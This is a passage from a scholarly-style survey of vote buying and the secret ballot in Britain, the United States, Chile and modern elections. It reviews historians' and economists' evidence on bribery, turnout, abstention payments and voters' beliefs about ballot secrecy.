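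The fall in the number of unseated MPs is weaker evidence, because the cost of a petition and the fear of exposing one's own side still deterred people from bringing one. Voters also disliked petitions. At Penryn and Falmouth in 1900, people alleged that "every man in the place was bought", but nobody petitioned, apparently because both parties had been buying votes. At Thanet in 1906, the Liberals believed that the winner, Harry Marks, had broken the spending limit and paid for treating, but they did not petition because they feared the cost and thought he would tamper with their witnesses.

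Yet most of these deterrents to petitioning existed before 1883, and 18 MPs still lost their seats after the 1880 election. Deterrents can hide a good deal of corruption at any one time, but they can explain a fall in petitions only if they grew stronger. The 1883 Act may have strengthened one of them, since petitioners who had been corrupt themselves now faced heavier penalties. Rix concludes that corruption declined, though by less than the petitions suggest.

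### Where the money went

Old-fashioned bribery survived in places. A petition at Worcester in 1906 uncovered corruption involving about 500 people. Candidates also hid spending. John Barker, a Liberal MP from 1906 to 1910, later admitted spending thousands of pounds above the limit in his two contests. A leading Liberal agent said in 1907 that every agent knew of cases in which someone had needed to "fake" the accounts.

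Other money moved to places that the Act did not cover. Pressure groups held meetings, rented rooms and put up posters that helped a candidate, and none of this appeared in his accounts. Liberals alleged that the drink trade had spent £100,000 on behalf of Conservatives in 1892, about a tenth of what all the candidates declared that year. In the next decade they worried more about the Tariff Reform League, which campaigned for taxes on imports. In February 1908, 133 Liberal and Labour MPs supported a protest in the Commons against its "secret funds", and James himself discussed a new law with the lord chancellor. Most of this spending went on persuading voters rather than bribing them, but it gave the rich a way round a limit meant to restrain them.

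Local parties also paid for dances and suppers between elections. James thought that bribing a man to profess a political faith was as harmful as bribing him to vote for it. The courts looked mainly at who had paid. In 1892 judges unseated the Conservative MPs for Hexham and Rochester for subsidising entertainments given by the local party or by the Primrose League, a Conservative society. In 1895 the MP for Lancaster kept his seat because he had not paid for his party's long programme of dances and potato pie suppers.

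Candidates could still spend their own money on "nursing" a constituency, which meant giving to its clubs, churches and charities for years before an election. Milner, the winner at York, complained in 1897 that "no pig, or cow, or horse dies in the constituency" without someone asking the member to help buy another. He was also expected to help build and repair every church and chapel, and to subscribe to the cricket and football clubs. Some MPs spent hundreds of pounds a year this way.

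Nursing a constituency worked under the secret ballot because it did not depend on knowing how anyone had voted. The member gave to everybody, hoped that enough of them would be grateful, and could judge the effect from the election result. He could also go on giving for years, unlike the party in Lima whose soup kitchen closed after polling day. Labour candidates could not afford to compete. In 1901 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, later the Liberal prime minister, called spending money for electoral influence "one of the great dangers now affecting our political system". But many MPs were local landowners or employers who would have been expected to support the cricket club whether or not they sat in Parliament, and it was hard to write a law that distinguished their charity from their efforts to win votes. Backbenchers introduced bills against nursing in 1911 and 1912, but neither got beyond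 a first reading.

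## The secret ballot in the United States, 1888 to the 1910s

American states began to adopt the Australian ballot in 1888, sixteen years after Britain's Ballot Act. Most Americans already voted on paper, but the parties printed the ballots, and anyone watching a polling place could usually tell which party a man had chosen. The new ballot hid his choice, but it was also longer and harder to fill in. Turnout fell afterward, and scholars still disagree about how much of the fall came from secrecy and the loss of bribes and how much came from the difficulty of the new ballot.

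### Voices and party tickets

Voting by voice was the usual method in the United States until the 1820s, according to the history magazine American Heritage. It became awkward as cities grew and more men could vote. Followers of Thomas Jefferson also hoped that a paper ballot would let workmen vote without fear of their employers. A few places kept voting by voice for decades. DeBats studies two of them, Alexandria, Virginia, and Newport, Kentucky, in *Vote Buying in Nineteenth Century US Elections*.

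Paper ballots did not bring the secrecy that the Jeffersonians wanted. Each party printed its own ballot, called a ticket, and gave it to voters, who put it in the box in public. Parties used different sizes and colours, as Teorell and colleagues note, so their poll watchers could follow a ticket from the agent's hand to the box. A vote buyer could be almost as sure of a man's vote as if the man had voted aloud.

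The ticket also listed one party's candidates for every office, from president down to municipal clerk. Guenther, in *Voting Alone*, explains that a man who wanted to support candidates of two parties had to tear up their tickets and paste the pieces together. One bribe therefore usually bought a vote in every contest, and the candidates could share the cost. If ten of them split a $5 bribe, each paid 50 cents.

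Guenther also points out that a party took little risk in bringing an undecided man to the polls with its ticket in his hand, because at worst he would not vote. Once the ballot was secret, he might vote for the other side, so the party had less reason to bring him.

Americans who worried about fraud long wanted voting to be more visible. In 1856 vigilantes in San Francisco displayed a ballot box with hidden compartments for false tickets, though DeBats finds no evidence that anyone used it in an election. Samuel Jollie, a New York music dealer, responded with a glass globe in an iron frame, so that bystanders could see every ticket go in. He sold 1,200 of them to New York City for the 1857 elections. Like the written polls that Parliament ordered in 1696, the globe made it harder to falsify the count, but it also made it easier to check whether people who sold their votes had voted as agreed.

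### Bribery laws and the men who broke them

DeBats writes that vote buying "has always been illegal", but Albion Blair, a judge who tried hundreds of vote sellers, wrote in *Corrupt Election Practices in Adams County, Ohio* (1917) that Ohio had no law against buying or selling votes until about 1889. As evidence, he described how two villages competing to be the county seat soon after the Civil War paid as much as $75 a vote. Citizens who wanted to prosecute the buyers learned from their lawyers that no law applied.

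Both statements are probably too sweeping. Ohio's constitution of 1851 already let the legislature bar anyone convicted of bribery from voting. But a law about electing officials may not have covered a vote on where to put a courthouse, which would explain the lawyers' advice. Whatever the law said at the time, Blair thought local politicians learned from the failure to prosecute that they could buy votes safely, and they began doing so in ordinary elections.

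Historians disagree more about how common the practice was. DeBats reports that Philip Converse, a political scientist, estimated that between 30% and 75% of votes in the crowded centres of large cities were fraudulent. Richard Bensel's study of 48 disputed congressional elections between 1851 and 1868 describes polling places full of drink and intimidation. DeBats replies that disputed elections are exceptional by definition, and that people who alleged fraud often wanted to change the rules in their own favour. In 1840 Abraham Lincoln, defending voice voting in Illinois, called "all this hue and cry about frauds" groundless.

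DeBats adds that party workers watched each other closely. In Alexandria and Newport no ward had more than 614 voters in a day, and he found no charge of bribery in the newspapers or court papers after the elections he studied. That is reasonable evidence for those two towns. The general argument is weaker, because rivals expose each other's bribery only if at least one side is not bribing voters itself. In many English boroughs both sides bribed, so nobody complained.

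This disagreement affects how to interpret the turnout figures. Before the reform, state turnout in presidential elections often exceeded 80% of eligible voters and sometimes 90%. It then fell sharply. Walter Dean Burnham, another political scientist, saw the high figures as evidence of a vigorous democracy that Americans later lost. Converse thought that many of the votes were fraudulent or bought, in which case part of the decline was an improvement.

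### Thirty-six states in ten years

The first two American laws for the Australian ballot came in 1888, one covering Louisville, Kentucky, and the other all of Massachusetts. Within a decade, 36 states had adopted it, according to Moskowitz and Rogowski's *Ballot Reform, the Personal Vote, and Political Representation in the United States*.

Such speed is surprising, because the legislators who passed these laws belonged to the parties that printed the tickets. But the official ballot, which the state printed, let party leaders control who ran under the party's name. Under the old system, local workers could betray a candidate by giving out tickets that left off his name, a practice known as ballot treachery.

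Supporters of the secret ballot expected it to change politics as a whole. Henry George, the economist and campaigner, predicted in 1883 that it "would be the greatest single reform". Moskowitz and Rogowski examined pensions, post offices, river and harbour projects, bills, speeches and votes, and found no systematic effect on what members of Congress did between 1880 and 1930.

Moskowitz and Rogowski explain why a simpler comparison would have misled them. Congressmen from states that adopted the secret ballot in 1890 sponsored more private bills (bills to help particular people) than congressmen from states that adopted it late. But in many cases they had already done so before 1890, and the number was rising in both groups. They therefore compared changes in states that had just adopted the ballot with changes in states that had not. Turnout studies need similar care, because turnout might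 have fallen in the 1890s even without the new ballot.

### Paying men to stay at home

In *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, Heckelman (1995) argues that bribes had brought some men to the polls who would otherwise have stayed home, since a man might lose half a day's work to cast one vote among thousands. Once parties could no longer check how these men voted, they stopped paying them, and the men stopped voting. Heckelman tested this explanation on elections for governor, controlling for other changes in electoral law, and estimated that the secret ballot lowered turnout by seven percentage points. If turnout had been 80%, that would mean about one in eleven voters stopped voting.

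The estimate fits his explanation, but it would also fit a party that kept paying, but for something else. Gary Cox and J. Morgan Kousser found evidence of such a change in New York. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), they examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916, then systematically searched contemporary newspapers for stories about elections. With these stories, they could check Converse's earlier argument that the secret ballot lowered recorded turnout by stopping rural corruption.

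Guenther summarises the finding that, once the ballot was secret, reports of vote buying declined and reports of men taking money to stay away from the polls increased. If Converse was right, stories of corruption should have become rare instead. The lower turnout in rural New York was therefore partly a result of men being paid not to vote.

Paying men not to vote suited small rural communities, because neighbours could see a man break the bargain by going to the polls.

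In Britain, Kam found signs that candidates had shifted their spending towards getting supporters to vote. High American turnout may explain why New York's parties found it more useful to pay opponents to stay home. When 80% or 90% of men already vote, a party has few non-voting supporters left to pay, but each opposing voter it keeps at home improves its margin by one vote.

Newspapers are an awkward source for this, since most of them supported a party and had reason to accuse the other one. But editors were partisan before and after the reform, so partisanship alone does not explain why their accusations changed. An editor might have given more space to a new trick than to an old one, which would exaggerate the shift. The study also covers only one state. Cox and Kousser themselves concluded that neither Converse's explanation nor Burnham's accounted well for the decline in turnout on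 its own, and that elements of both were needed. The strongest support for the effect of the new election laws came from the elections around 1890.

### Two layouts for one secret ballot

American states arranged the official ballot in two ways. If four parties each ran candidates for 15 posts, an "office bloc" ballot listed the 60 names in 15 groups, one for each post. To support one party throughout, a voter had to find its candidate in every group and make 15 marks. A "party column" ballot listed each party's 15 candidates in a column under the party's name, often with a picture such as an eagle or a rooster. In many states, a single cross at the top of the column was a vote for all 15.

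Both layouts hid the vote equally well, but the office bloc was much harder to use. This lets a researcher separate the effect of secrecy from that of difficulty. If turnout fell because parties could no longer check the votes they paid for, it should have fallen under either layout. Reed's *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) made this comparison for governors' elections from 1870 to 1910:

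| Ballot | Can a watcher learn the choice? | Effort needed to support one party throughout | Change in turnout after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party ticket | Usually | Very little | (the starting point) |
| Party column | No | Little | No decline |
| Office bloc | No | A good deal | Significant decline |

These results count against the view that turnout fell mainly because men no longer received bribes. They are also compatible with Heckelman's estimate of a seven-point drop, which may be an average of two different effects. If half the states had used the office bloc and turnout there had fallen 14 points, while turnout in the other half had not fallen at all, the average drop would be seven points.

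However, states chose their own ballot layouts. Where party organisations were strong, legislators had good reason to choose the party-column ballot, which made it easy to vote for a whole party. These organisations may also have worked harder to bring men to the polls, or paid more of them to come, which would have hidden a loss of turnout caused by secrecy. Reed's comparison makes it unlikely that secrecy always reduced turnout, but it may still have done so where parties had been buying votes.

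Guenther offers another explanation for the decline in turnout, which is that the secret ballot weakened social pressure to vote. He linked results for state legislative districts in 18 states with national returns and found that turnout dropped steeply even where parties had had no incentive to buy votes. When a man had to carry a party's ticket to the box in front of friends and workmates, he had a reason to turn up and vote as they did. With a secret ballot, they could no longer see whom he supported, so he gained less approval by voting.

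This explanation is hard to reconcile with Reed's result, since party-column and office-bloc ballots both hid votes from neighbours. Guenther's evidence still weakens the assumption that every vote that disappeared after the reform had been bought.

### Men who could not read the ballot

The party ticket was easier to use for a man who could not read. He could ask somebody he trusted for the right one, recognise it by its colour or picture, and drop it in the box. The official ballot gave him a list of names instead. An immigrant who read only German or Polish had the same difficulty if the list was in English. In practice the new ballot worked as a literacy test, and the office bloc format made the test harder.

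Legislators could allow someone to help a voter who could not read, but the helper would then learn his choice, as Disraeli had objected in Britain. If they allowed no help, every man who could not mark his ballot alone would lose his vote. Printing a picture, such as an eagle, at the head of each party's column partly solved the problem, because a voter could find the picture without reading and still mark his ballot in private.

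The secret ballot was hard to use for people who could not read, and Southern legislatures deliberately used this against Black voters, many of whom had been born into slavery and never had the chance to go to school. Tennessee's secret ballot law of 1889 at first applied only to the larger towns and counties, where many of the state's Black voters lived. Under the Arkansas law of 1891, only election officials could help a man mark his ballot. Most of the officials were Democrats, so a Black Republican who could not read had to tell his opponents how he wanted to vote and rely on them to mark the ballot correctly.

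These laws also make the evidence on bribery harder to interpret. Poor men were the cheapest to bribe and the most likely to be unable to read. A ballot that kept them from voting would reduce bribery even if it did nothing to hide votes from buyers. Any fall in vote buying after the reform may therefore have happened partly because some men no longer had a usable vote to sell.

### From bribing voters to cheating on the count

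In *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, Teorell and Kuo (2017) studied elections to the House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930. They measured fraud from the allegations in 465 petitions to the House, most of which came from the losing side. They found that the Australian ballot and laws that disfranchised voters each reduced vote buying and intimidation.

They also found that the Australian ballot increased registration fraud and ballot fraud. They call this an "iatrogenic effect", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. This is plausible because a party that could no longer tell whether 50 men had voted as agreed might prefer to add 50 false names to the register or bribe the official who counted the votes. The official could show the party what he had done, while voters in private booths could not.

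Petitions are an imperfect measure of fraud, for the same reasons as in Britain. They show what losing candidates chose to allege, and the secret ballot may have changed which charges they made. A loser could still prove that his opponent had paid a man, but not that the man had voted as agreed. He might therefore have dropped the charge of bribery and complained about the register, for which there were documents. This would make the switch from bribery to registration fraud look larger than it was, although it seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

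*Vote Early and Vote Often?*, however, suggests that the secret ballot reduced one kind of fraud, voting in more than one state. Until states agreed to hold federal elections on the same November day, a man could vote at home and then travel to a neighbouring state to vote again. Turnout in a county fell when the nearest state moved to the common date, which suggests that the change stopped some of these repeaters. The fall was larger in states that had not yet adopted the secret ballot, which is consistent with secrecy having already made repeat voting less common elsewhere. A party may have been less willing to pay a stranger's train fare when it could not see how he voted. This finding and Teorell and Kuo's can both be true, because they counted cheating with registers and ballots, whereas a repeater was usually a real person whom somebody had to reward.

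### Adams County, Ohio

Ohio adopted the Australian ballot in 1891. Almost twenty years later, Judge Blair found that a large share of the voters in Adams County, a rural county on the Ohio River, were still selling their votes. When Blair was a schoolboy, he and his friends bought votes for a candidate whose victory would get them teaching certificates. Their purchases put the candidate 71 votes ahead of the rest of his party in their precinct, and he won the county by 37.

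Both parties' candidates had reason to want the payments to stop. Teaching Cleveland's *Ohio county was poster child of voter fraud* (2017) quotes the historian Gist, who wrote that a candidate had to pay his party a year's salary to help finance the bribes. According to Blair, the candidates eventually signed an agreement not to buy votes and deposited $10,000 in a bank to pay for prosecuting anyone who did. The election that autumn was clean.

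The voters who had lost their money were furious, and so were the party workers who used to distribute it. Before the next election the candidates signed a similar agreement, and more than 100 vote sellers from one township held a meeting. An old man proposed that they all vote against whichever party had signed first, so that nobody would ever sign first again. They did, and that party's candidates lost. In later campaigns each party asked the other to sign first, and the buying resumed.

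Cicero noticed the same resentment among Roman voters who thought that somebody had kept back their bribes. The Ohio vote sellers were better organised, and their plan required only one simple rule. The secret ballot protected the men who followed that rule because parties could not prove who had voted against them.

Blair became a judge when his predecessor died, and he won election to the post in 1904, when Theodore Roosevelt headed the Republican ticket. He had signed an agreement against bribery and expected to lose because of it. When he signed another in his next campaign, every Republican candidate for county office withdrew in protest on the last day for filling vacancies. The party found replacements before midnight, and Blair won again.

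In early autumn 1910 a grand jury refused to act. The prosecutor told Blair that jurors would not indict members of their own party. After the November election, detectives in two townships heard men openly discussing what they had received for their votes. The prosecutor then fell ill, so Blair, a Republican, was able to replace him with the Democrats' county chairman. The two of them and the sheriff chose a new grand jury of seven Republicans, seven Democrats and a Prohibitionist. Bank cashiers told the jury how much money the parties had withdrawn, but the men who had paid it out claimed they could not remember any names.

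The jury still had enough evidence to indict 31 men. One was Jesse Grooms, who had boasted of selling his vote and admitted it in court. Blair took away his vote for five years, fined him $25 and sentenced him to six months in a workhouse, but suspended everything except the loss of his vote and $10 of the fine. Six others, who had relied on the buyers' silence, pleaded guilty only after Blair told one of them how much he had received and that the money had changed hands at a lumber yard around midnight. Blair fined each of them $200, sentenced them to nine months in the workhouse and took away their votes for five years.

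The difference between the two sentences gave every other seller a reason to confess. All of them stood to lose their votes if convicted, so the choice was between paying $10 now and risking a $200 fine. On the fines alone, confessing was cheaper for anyone who thought his chance of conviction was above 5%, and the threat of nine months in the workhouse lowered that figure much further. Each man who confessed could also name others, which made keeping quiet riskier. Blair asked sellers only to tell the truth and gave them leniency at once, whereas the English act of 1729 had offered immunity to an informer only if a court convicted the man he named.

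News of the sentences spread by telephone on a Saturday. When Blair arrived by train at five o'clock on Monday morning, a crowd of men was waiting to plead guilty, and he sentenced 241 people that day. Buyers who had said they could not remember whom they had paid now gave names. One of them made eight trips of about 14 miles each to be sure that he had named everybody he had paid.

Blair gives the final number of men he disfranchised once as 1,691 and once as 1,961. The first must be right, because he also says they were 26% of the county's 6,505 voters. It also fits the title of his 1911 magazine article, "Seventeen Hundred Rural Vote-Sellers", which Ironic Sans' *The Voter Fraud That Time Forgot* lists among its sources.

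The true number of sellers was probably higher. The New York Evening Post's *Selling Votes*, written when the grand jury had indicted about 1,100 men, reports that Blair and the prosecutor thought these were only a third of the guilty. That would make about 3,300 sellers, almost half of the county's 7,210 adult men. Gist put the money spent in November 1910 at $20,000 and the average price of a vote at $8, which would have bought only 2,500 votes. Prices ranged from a drink of whiskey to $25.

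These figures do not show how buyers made sure of a vote in a private booth. Sometimes they plainly did not, since Blair describes a man who took $5 from one side and then $10 from the other. Ohio's ballots had no numbered stubs until 1931, so chain voting would have been possible, but Blair does not report any. Perhaps most of the money went to men who already supported the party that paid them. The county's politics had been bitter since the Civil War, and sellers seem to have thought they were owed the payment. If a party refused to pay, they might stay home or vote for the other side out of spite.

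In March 1911 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the legislature's power to take the vote from people convicted of selling it. Liquor interests later persuaded the legislature to pass a bill restoring the men's voting rights early, but Governor Cox vetoed it. Blair blamed vote selling on corrupt politics, but he also compared precincts by when they had given up their saloons. In the first precinct to give them up, 3% of voters had sold their votes, compared with 51% in the last, though the two precincts may have differed in other ways.

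In January 1917 Blair told a conference in Washington that Adams County had held clean elections ever since, though he was hardly a neutral witness. The men who had sold their votes could not vote for the first five years, so the election of November 1916 was the first real test of whether they had stopped selling them.

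## Testing whether secrecy ends vote buying, from Chile in 1958 to now

Britain and the American states adopted the secret ballot while their electorates and incomes were growing, so that growth may partly explain any later fall in bribery. A better test compares places that adopted the secret ballot at the same time and under the same law, but differed in how tightly voters had been controlled beforehand. Economists have made this comparison for Chile, which introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958.

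### Chile's estate workers

Permanent workers called *inquilinos* lived on landlords' large estates in central Chile, often for generations. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2008) quotes a speech that Martones, a Socialist senator, gave in the debate on the reform. He told the Conservatives that without the old electoral law his party would have 18 senators instead of nine, and theirs would have two or three. When they laughed, he replied that their strength in two rural provinces matched the number of *inquilinos* on Conservative estates there.

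Baland and Robinson explain how a landlord could control a worker's vote without paying for it. In a simplified version with invented figures, the worker would need $20 to make up for the effort of working hard. The landlord sees only whether the crop is good, which happens 80% of the time if the worker works hard and 40% of the time if he does not, so the landlord pays him only for a good crop. The payment must be at least $50, because hard work raises the worker's chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 40% of $50 just covers the $20 of effort. The worker then expects to earn $40, or $20 after subtracting his effort. If he could clear only $5 elsewhere, staying on the estate is worth $15 more to him than leaving.

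A landlord who can see how a tenant votes can threaten to evict him. A tenant who would give up $10 to avoid voting Conservative will still vote Conservative if eviction would cost him $15. The landlord already has to give him that $15 to get the crop harvested, so the vote costs the landlord nothing extra.

This also made landlords the cheapest suppliers of votes. Suppose the left-wing party will pay up to $30 for a vote. To outbid it for a left-leaning self-employed farmer, the right-wing party must pay $30 plus $10 to compensate him for voting against his preference. It can buy an estate worker's vote from his landlord for $30, and the landlord keeps the money. Baland and Robinson think the arrangement suited towns less well. Factories probably paid smaller premiums of this kind, and a worker dismissed in a city could more easily find another job.

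Under the secret ballot, landlords could still evict *inquilinos* but could no longer see how they voted. To measure the effect, Baland and Robinson compared the right-wing parties' vote share in each municipality before and after the reform, using elections from 1949 to 1965, and tested whether it fell more where *inquilinos* made up more of the electorate. Before the reform, the right won a larger share of the vote in municipalities with more *inquilinos*. This gap held steady from one election to the next until the reform, then disappeared.

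A slow decline in the landlords' power should have narrowed the gap before 1958, but the gap was steady until then. Another change might have affected the same workers at the same time, such as a rival party starting to organise on the estates. But landlords had less to fear from such a party while they could still see the votes, so the secret ballot may have made organising worthwhile. An earlier study by Daniel Hellinger found that the link between *inquilinos* and the right weakened gradually between the presidential elections of 1958 and 1970, both held after the reform. Baland and Robinson consider his sample biased, but if he was right, some workers may have needed several elections to trust the new ballot.

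The reform also lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where the *inquilino* system predominated, according to a follow-up study that Bellemare reports in *Land and Politics*. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with an estate. Some of the fall may instead reflect fear that a Congress elected by independent workers would tax or divide large estates. That part of the fall would still be a consequence of the secret ballot, but it would not measure what the votes had been worth.

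The Chilean evidence is strong on the control of voters by threat, which Henry Bruce had expected the secret ballot to end in England. It is less informative about cash bribes, because the workers were mostly obeying a landlord, not selling their votes.

### Whether bribery declined before the ballot arrived

While Baland and Robinson study the effects of the secret ballot, Aidt and Jensen ask why countries adopted it, and they argue that vote buying was often already in decline. Their model has a rich minority party that buys votes and a poorer majority party that would gain from secrecy. As people become richer, a given sum matters less to them, so each vote costs more. People who move to towns or go to school also become harder to watch and less deferential. As a result, the minority party buys fewer votes and wins fewer elections.

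The majority party can propose the secret ballot only when it wins, and the minority party can block the proposal at some cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding power is worth 100 to the minority party, which would win 40% of elections under the secret ballot. Bribery raises this to 60%, a gain worth 20 per election, and the bribes cost 5. The party still loses 40% of elections and must then spend 10 to block the reform again, an average of 4 per election. It comes out 11 ahead per election on average, so it blocks the reform. If votes become so expensive that bribery raises its chances only to 45%, the party gains 5 but spends 4 on bribes and an average of 5.5 on blocking, so it is better off accepting the reform.

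Aidt and Jensen tested the idea with event history analysis, which treats each year of open voting as a year in which a country could abandon it. A country leaves the data once it adopts an effective secret ballot. The method estimates how the chance of adoption in a given year depends on income, urbanization, the size of the electorate and other conditions. It also controls for the number of years already passed, so that a trend that coincided with rising income is not mistaken for an effect of income.

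Their first sample covers eleven Western European countries, the United States, Canada and New Zealand from 1820 to 1913. The Netherlands adopted the secret ballot first, in 1849, and France and Germany last, in 1913. A country with average characteristics had a 0.3% chance of adopting it in any one year. Raising income per head by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in the sample, increased that chance to 2.6%. Over twenty years, the chance of adoption would be about 6% at the first rate and 41% at the second.

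The second sample covers American states from 1840 to 1950, and the yearly chance rises only from 0.21% to 0.37% in the same comparison. States with more schooling also adopted the secret ballot earlier. States where the largest farms held more of the land adopted it later, which fits the Chilean case, where landlords stood to lose votes. Neither sample gave much support to the idea that extending the vote led to the secret ballot.

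The first result rests on at most 14 reforms. When Aidt and Jensen compared each country only with its own past, the effect of income was barely statistically significant. The American result is also hard to reconcile with the fact that 36 states adopted the secret ballot within a decade, since incomes do not rise that abruptly. Aidt and Jensen found few signs that states had copied their neighbours, but their test would not detect the influence of a national campaign that reached every state at once.

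They then used turnout to check whether the vote market was the link. If vote buying had already shrunk in richer places, fewer people there were voting for the money, and turnout should have fallen less when the secret ballot was introduced. They found this pattern in governors' elections in 48 states from 1870 to 1950. Their estimates imply that turnout fell by about 12 percentage points where people averaged three years of schooling, and by less than two points where they averaged five. Above 5.3 years, it rose. The model cannot explain a rise, but Aidt and Jensen suggest that some people may have found voting more rewarding once it was private.

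The same pattern could have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve bribery. People with more schooling could fill in the long official ballot more easily, so fewer of them would have given up voting. Reed's finding that turnout fell only under the harder ballot layout is consistent with this. Aidt and Jensen's theory also implies that schooling should have lowered turnout under open voting by weakening the vote market, but in their data states with more schooling had higher turnout.

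One study of Britain compared turnout in 1868 and 1874, before and after the Ballot Act, in 65 single-member constituencies. It used the number of people per house as a rough measure of how urban each one was. As predicted, turnout held up better in the denser constituencies, though a result that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The overall fall in turnout was too small to distinguish from chance. Turnout is also an ambiguous measure of bribery, because it can rise when voters no longer fear a landlord, as may have happened in Imperial Germany.

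Aidt and Jensen's account complicates the British and American comparisons more than the Chilean one, because a gradual rise in incomes is unlikely to have closed Chile's steady gap so abruptly.

### When a buyer prefers abstention

Secret ballots can lead buyers to pay people to abstain instead of paying for their votes, as apparently happened in New York. The economists John Morgan and Felix Várdy modelled both practices under open and secret ballots. They called paying for votes "positive" vote buying and paying for abstention "negative" vote buying, according to *Vote buying, beliefs, and the secret ballot* by Justesen, Bøttkjær and colleagues. A much simpler calculation, with invented prices, shows what the choice between the two depends on.

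Suppose a voter who supports the other side wants $8 to stay home and $10 to switch. Under open voting, a switch improves the buyer's margin by two votes, so it costs him $5 per vote. An abstention improves it by only one vote and costs $8, so he pays for switches.

In the simple bribery model, a vote buyer facing a secret ballot must expect to pay 10*q*/(2*q* − 1) to switch a vote, where *q* is the chance that his signal of the vote is right. At *q* = 0.75 this is $15, or $7.50 for each vote gained, and he still prefers to buy switches. At *q* = 0.7 it is $17.50, or $8.75 for each vote gained, and he does better to pay the voter to stay home. His preference changes at about *q* = 0.73. Buyers can therefore move entirely to buying abstention even if the ballot is not perfectly secret, but a ballot that hides votes only slightly may leave them buying switches.

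The price of abstention also matters. If the man wanted only $4 to stay at home, the buyer would pay him to do so even under open voting. A labourer who loses half a day's wages by voting might accept that price. A committed partisan might want nearly as much to stay at home as to change sides, and secrecy would lead the buyer to pay this kind of opponent to abstain instead of paying for his vote.

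### Paying by a small group's result

Buyers can also keep paying for choices by using published results, as Roman candidates did when they promised money to a whole century. Rueda (2015), in *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, shows how a broker, the local agent who hands out a party's money, can do this with very little information. The broker sets a target for the candidate's votes at the polling station and bribes the same people at the next election only if the total reaches it. The broker does not need to know how any individual votes, or even how many of the people who took bribes kept their promise.

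In an invented example, a broker bribes five people at a station where ten others also vote. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of supporting her candidate, so she expects five votes from them and sets the target at ten. If all five bribed voters keep their promises, the station reaches the target whenever at least five of the ten support the candidate, which happens 62% of the time. If one bribed voter votes the other way while the other four comply, the station needs at least six of the ten, which happens 38% of the time. Cheating raises his chance of losing future bribes by about 25 percentage points. If voting as asked costs him $10, he will keep his promise as long as those bribes are worth at least $41 to him.

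With more people voting at the station, chance variation in their votes hides his defection:

| Unbribed voters at the station | Chance that one defection misses the target | Value of future bribes needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | $41 |
| 100 | 8.0% | $126 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | $396 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of unbribed voters roughly triples what the broker must offer. Larger counting units therefore make the method more expensive, but a wealthy party might still use it at a station of a hundred voters.

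The broker also punishes people who keep their word. Even if all five vote as asked, she cuts them off 38% of the time, because most of the other ten happen to vote against her candidate. A lower target would spare more loyal voters, but a single defection would then be less likely to bring the vote total below it.

The scheme also depends on what the five expect of each other. If one of them expects the other four to vote against the candidate, his own vote has only about a 1% chance of deciding whether the station reaches the target, so he has no reason to keep his promise either. Trust among neighbours can therefore help the broker. Rueda finds that vote buying is easier when voters care about one another's welfare. In this example, a man who cheats may cost his neighbours their bribes as well as losing his own. If he values each dollar they lose at ten cents, future bribes worth $29 to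 each of the five are enough to keep him loyal.

Larger stations do not deter a broker who already knows everyone's preferences. If she knows that 500 of 1,000 people will vote for her candidate without a bribe, and she pays five more, she can tell from a total of 504 that somebody cheated. This assumes that nobody falls ill or changes their mind on the day. In practice some people will, so larger stations should still make even a well-informed broker's work harder. Rueda reports that a survey from Nigeria is consistent with his model. His later finding that vote buying in Colombia is rarer where polling stations are larger is also consistent with it. Neither shows directly that brokers set vote targets like this.

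### Believing that the vote is secret

In the experiments by Ascencio and Chang, an offer made people doubt that their vote was secret. The researchers' model explains how this could happen. A strong candidate can check votes and punish defectors, a weak one cannot, and the voter does not know which kind she faces. If only strong candidates make offers, an offer convinces her that her vote is not secret, even if she had thought that only one candidate in a thousand could check votes. She will then comply if the punishment outweighs her dislike of voting that way.

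The weak point is the assumption that weak candidates never bluff. In Ascencio and Chang's laboratory game, strong candidates offered money about 64% of the time and weak ones about 18%. Since 40% of candidates were strong, a voter who received an offer had roughly a 70% chance of facing a strong candidate. The students put that chance at 75% on average, after Ascencio and Chang accounted for how sure they were, so the students were not especially gullible.

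The offer also raised the chance of a vote for the buyer by about 51 percentage points among students whose beliefs it did not change, compared with 78 points among those it convinced completely. About two-thirds of its effect therefore did not come from changing beliefs. Some students may have felt they owed the candidate a vote, and others may have assumed from the start that he could see their choice.

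*Vote buying and redistribution* (Guerra and Justesen, 2022) reports an experiment in Nairobi, mostly with people from the poor district of Kibera. One of two computer-simulated candidates offered money to some of the poorer participants, who could keep it however they voted. People who accepted the money tended to favour that candidate, perhaps partly out of gratitude, but those who refused it or received no offer turned against him. A buyer may therefore lose votes by paying openly.

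Surveys link vote-buying offers to doubt about ballot secrecy. In Mexico in 2012, Ascencio and Chang estimate, 74% of people who had not received an offer agreed completely that their vote was secret, compared with 64% of those who had. In African countries, 66% of people who had never received a gift from a politician thought it not at all likely that powerful people could find out how they voted, compared with 53% of those who had often received one. These figures cannot establish whether the offers caused the doubt, since brokers would have reason to target people who already distrusted the ballot.

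Justesen and colleagues examined whether people who doubt that the ballot is secret are more likely to vote as the buyer wants. They surveyed 3,210 South Africans after the 2016 municipal elections. About 6% said that a party had offered them something for their vote, most often a food parcel. A quarter thought it likely or very likely that powerful people could find out how they had voted. The researchers believe that the governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), could do very little checking, because South Africa has a fairly effective and independent electoral commission. Spreading a rumour that it could check votes would cost the party much less than checking them.

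Overall, people who had received an ANC offer were not reliably more likely to vote for the party. The same was true among those who thought it very unlikely that their vote would be discovered. Among those who thought discovery very likely, an offer was associated with an increase of 18 percentage points in the chance of voting ANC. If gratitude were the main reason people kept such bargains, offers should also have worked on voters who were confident their ballot was secret. The result held after controlling for how strongly people felt bound to return favours.

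However, the ANC chose whom to approach, and it may have approached people who were already inclined to vote for it. The researchers controlled for whether each person felt close to the party, but that is a rough measure. The largest effect is also based on few people. If people who received offers doubted the ballot's secrecy as often as everyone else, fewer than 20 people in the survey had received an offer and thought their vote was very likely to be discovered. The estimate for this group depends partly on a trend fitted across all five levels of doubt. People who doubted the ballot's secrecy were also somewhat more likely to vote for the ANC without any offer, which suggests that some of them voted for the party out of fear.

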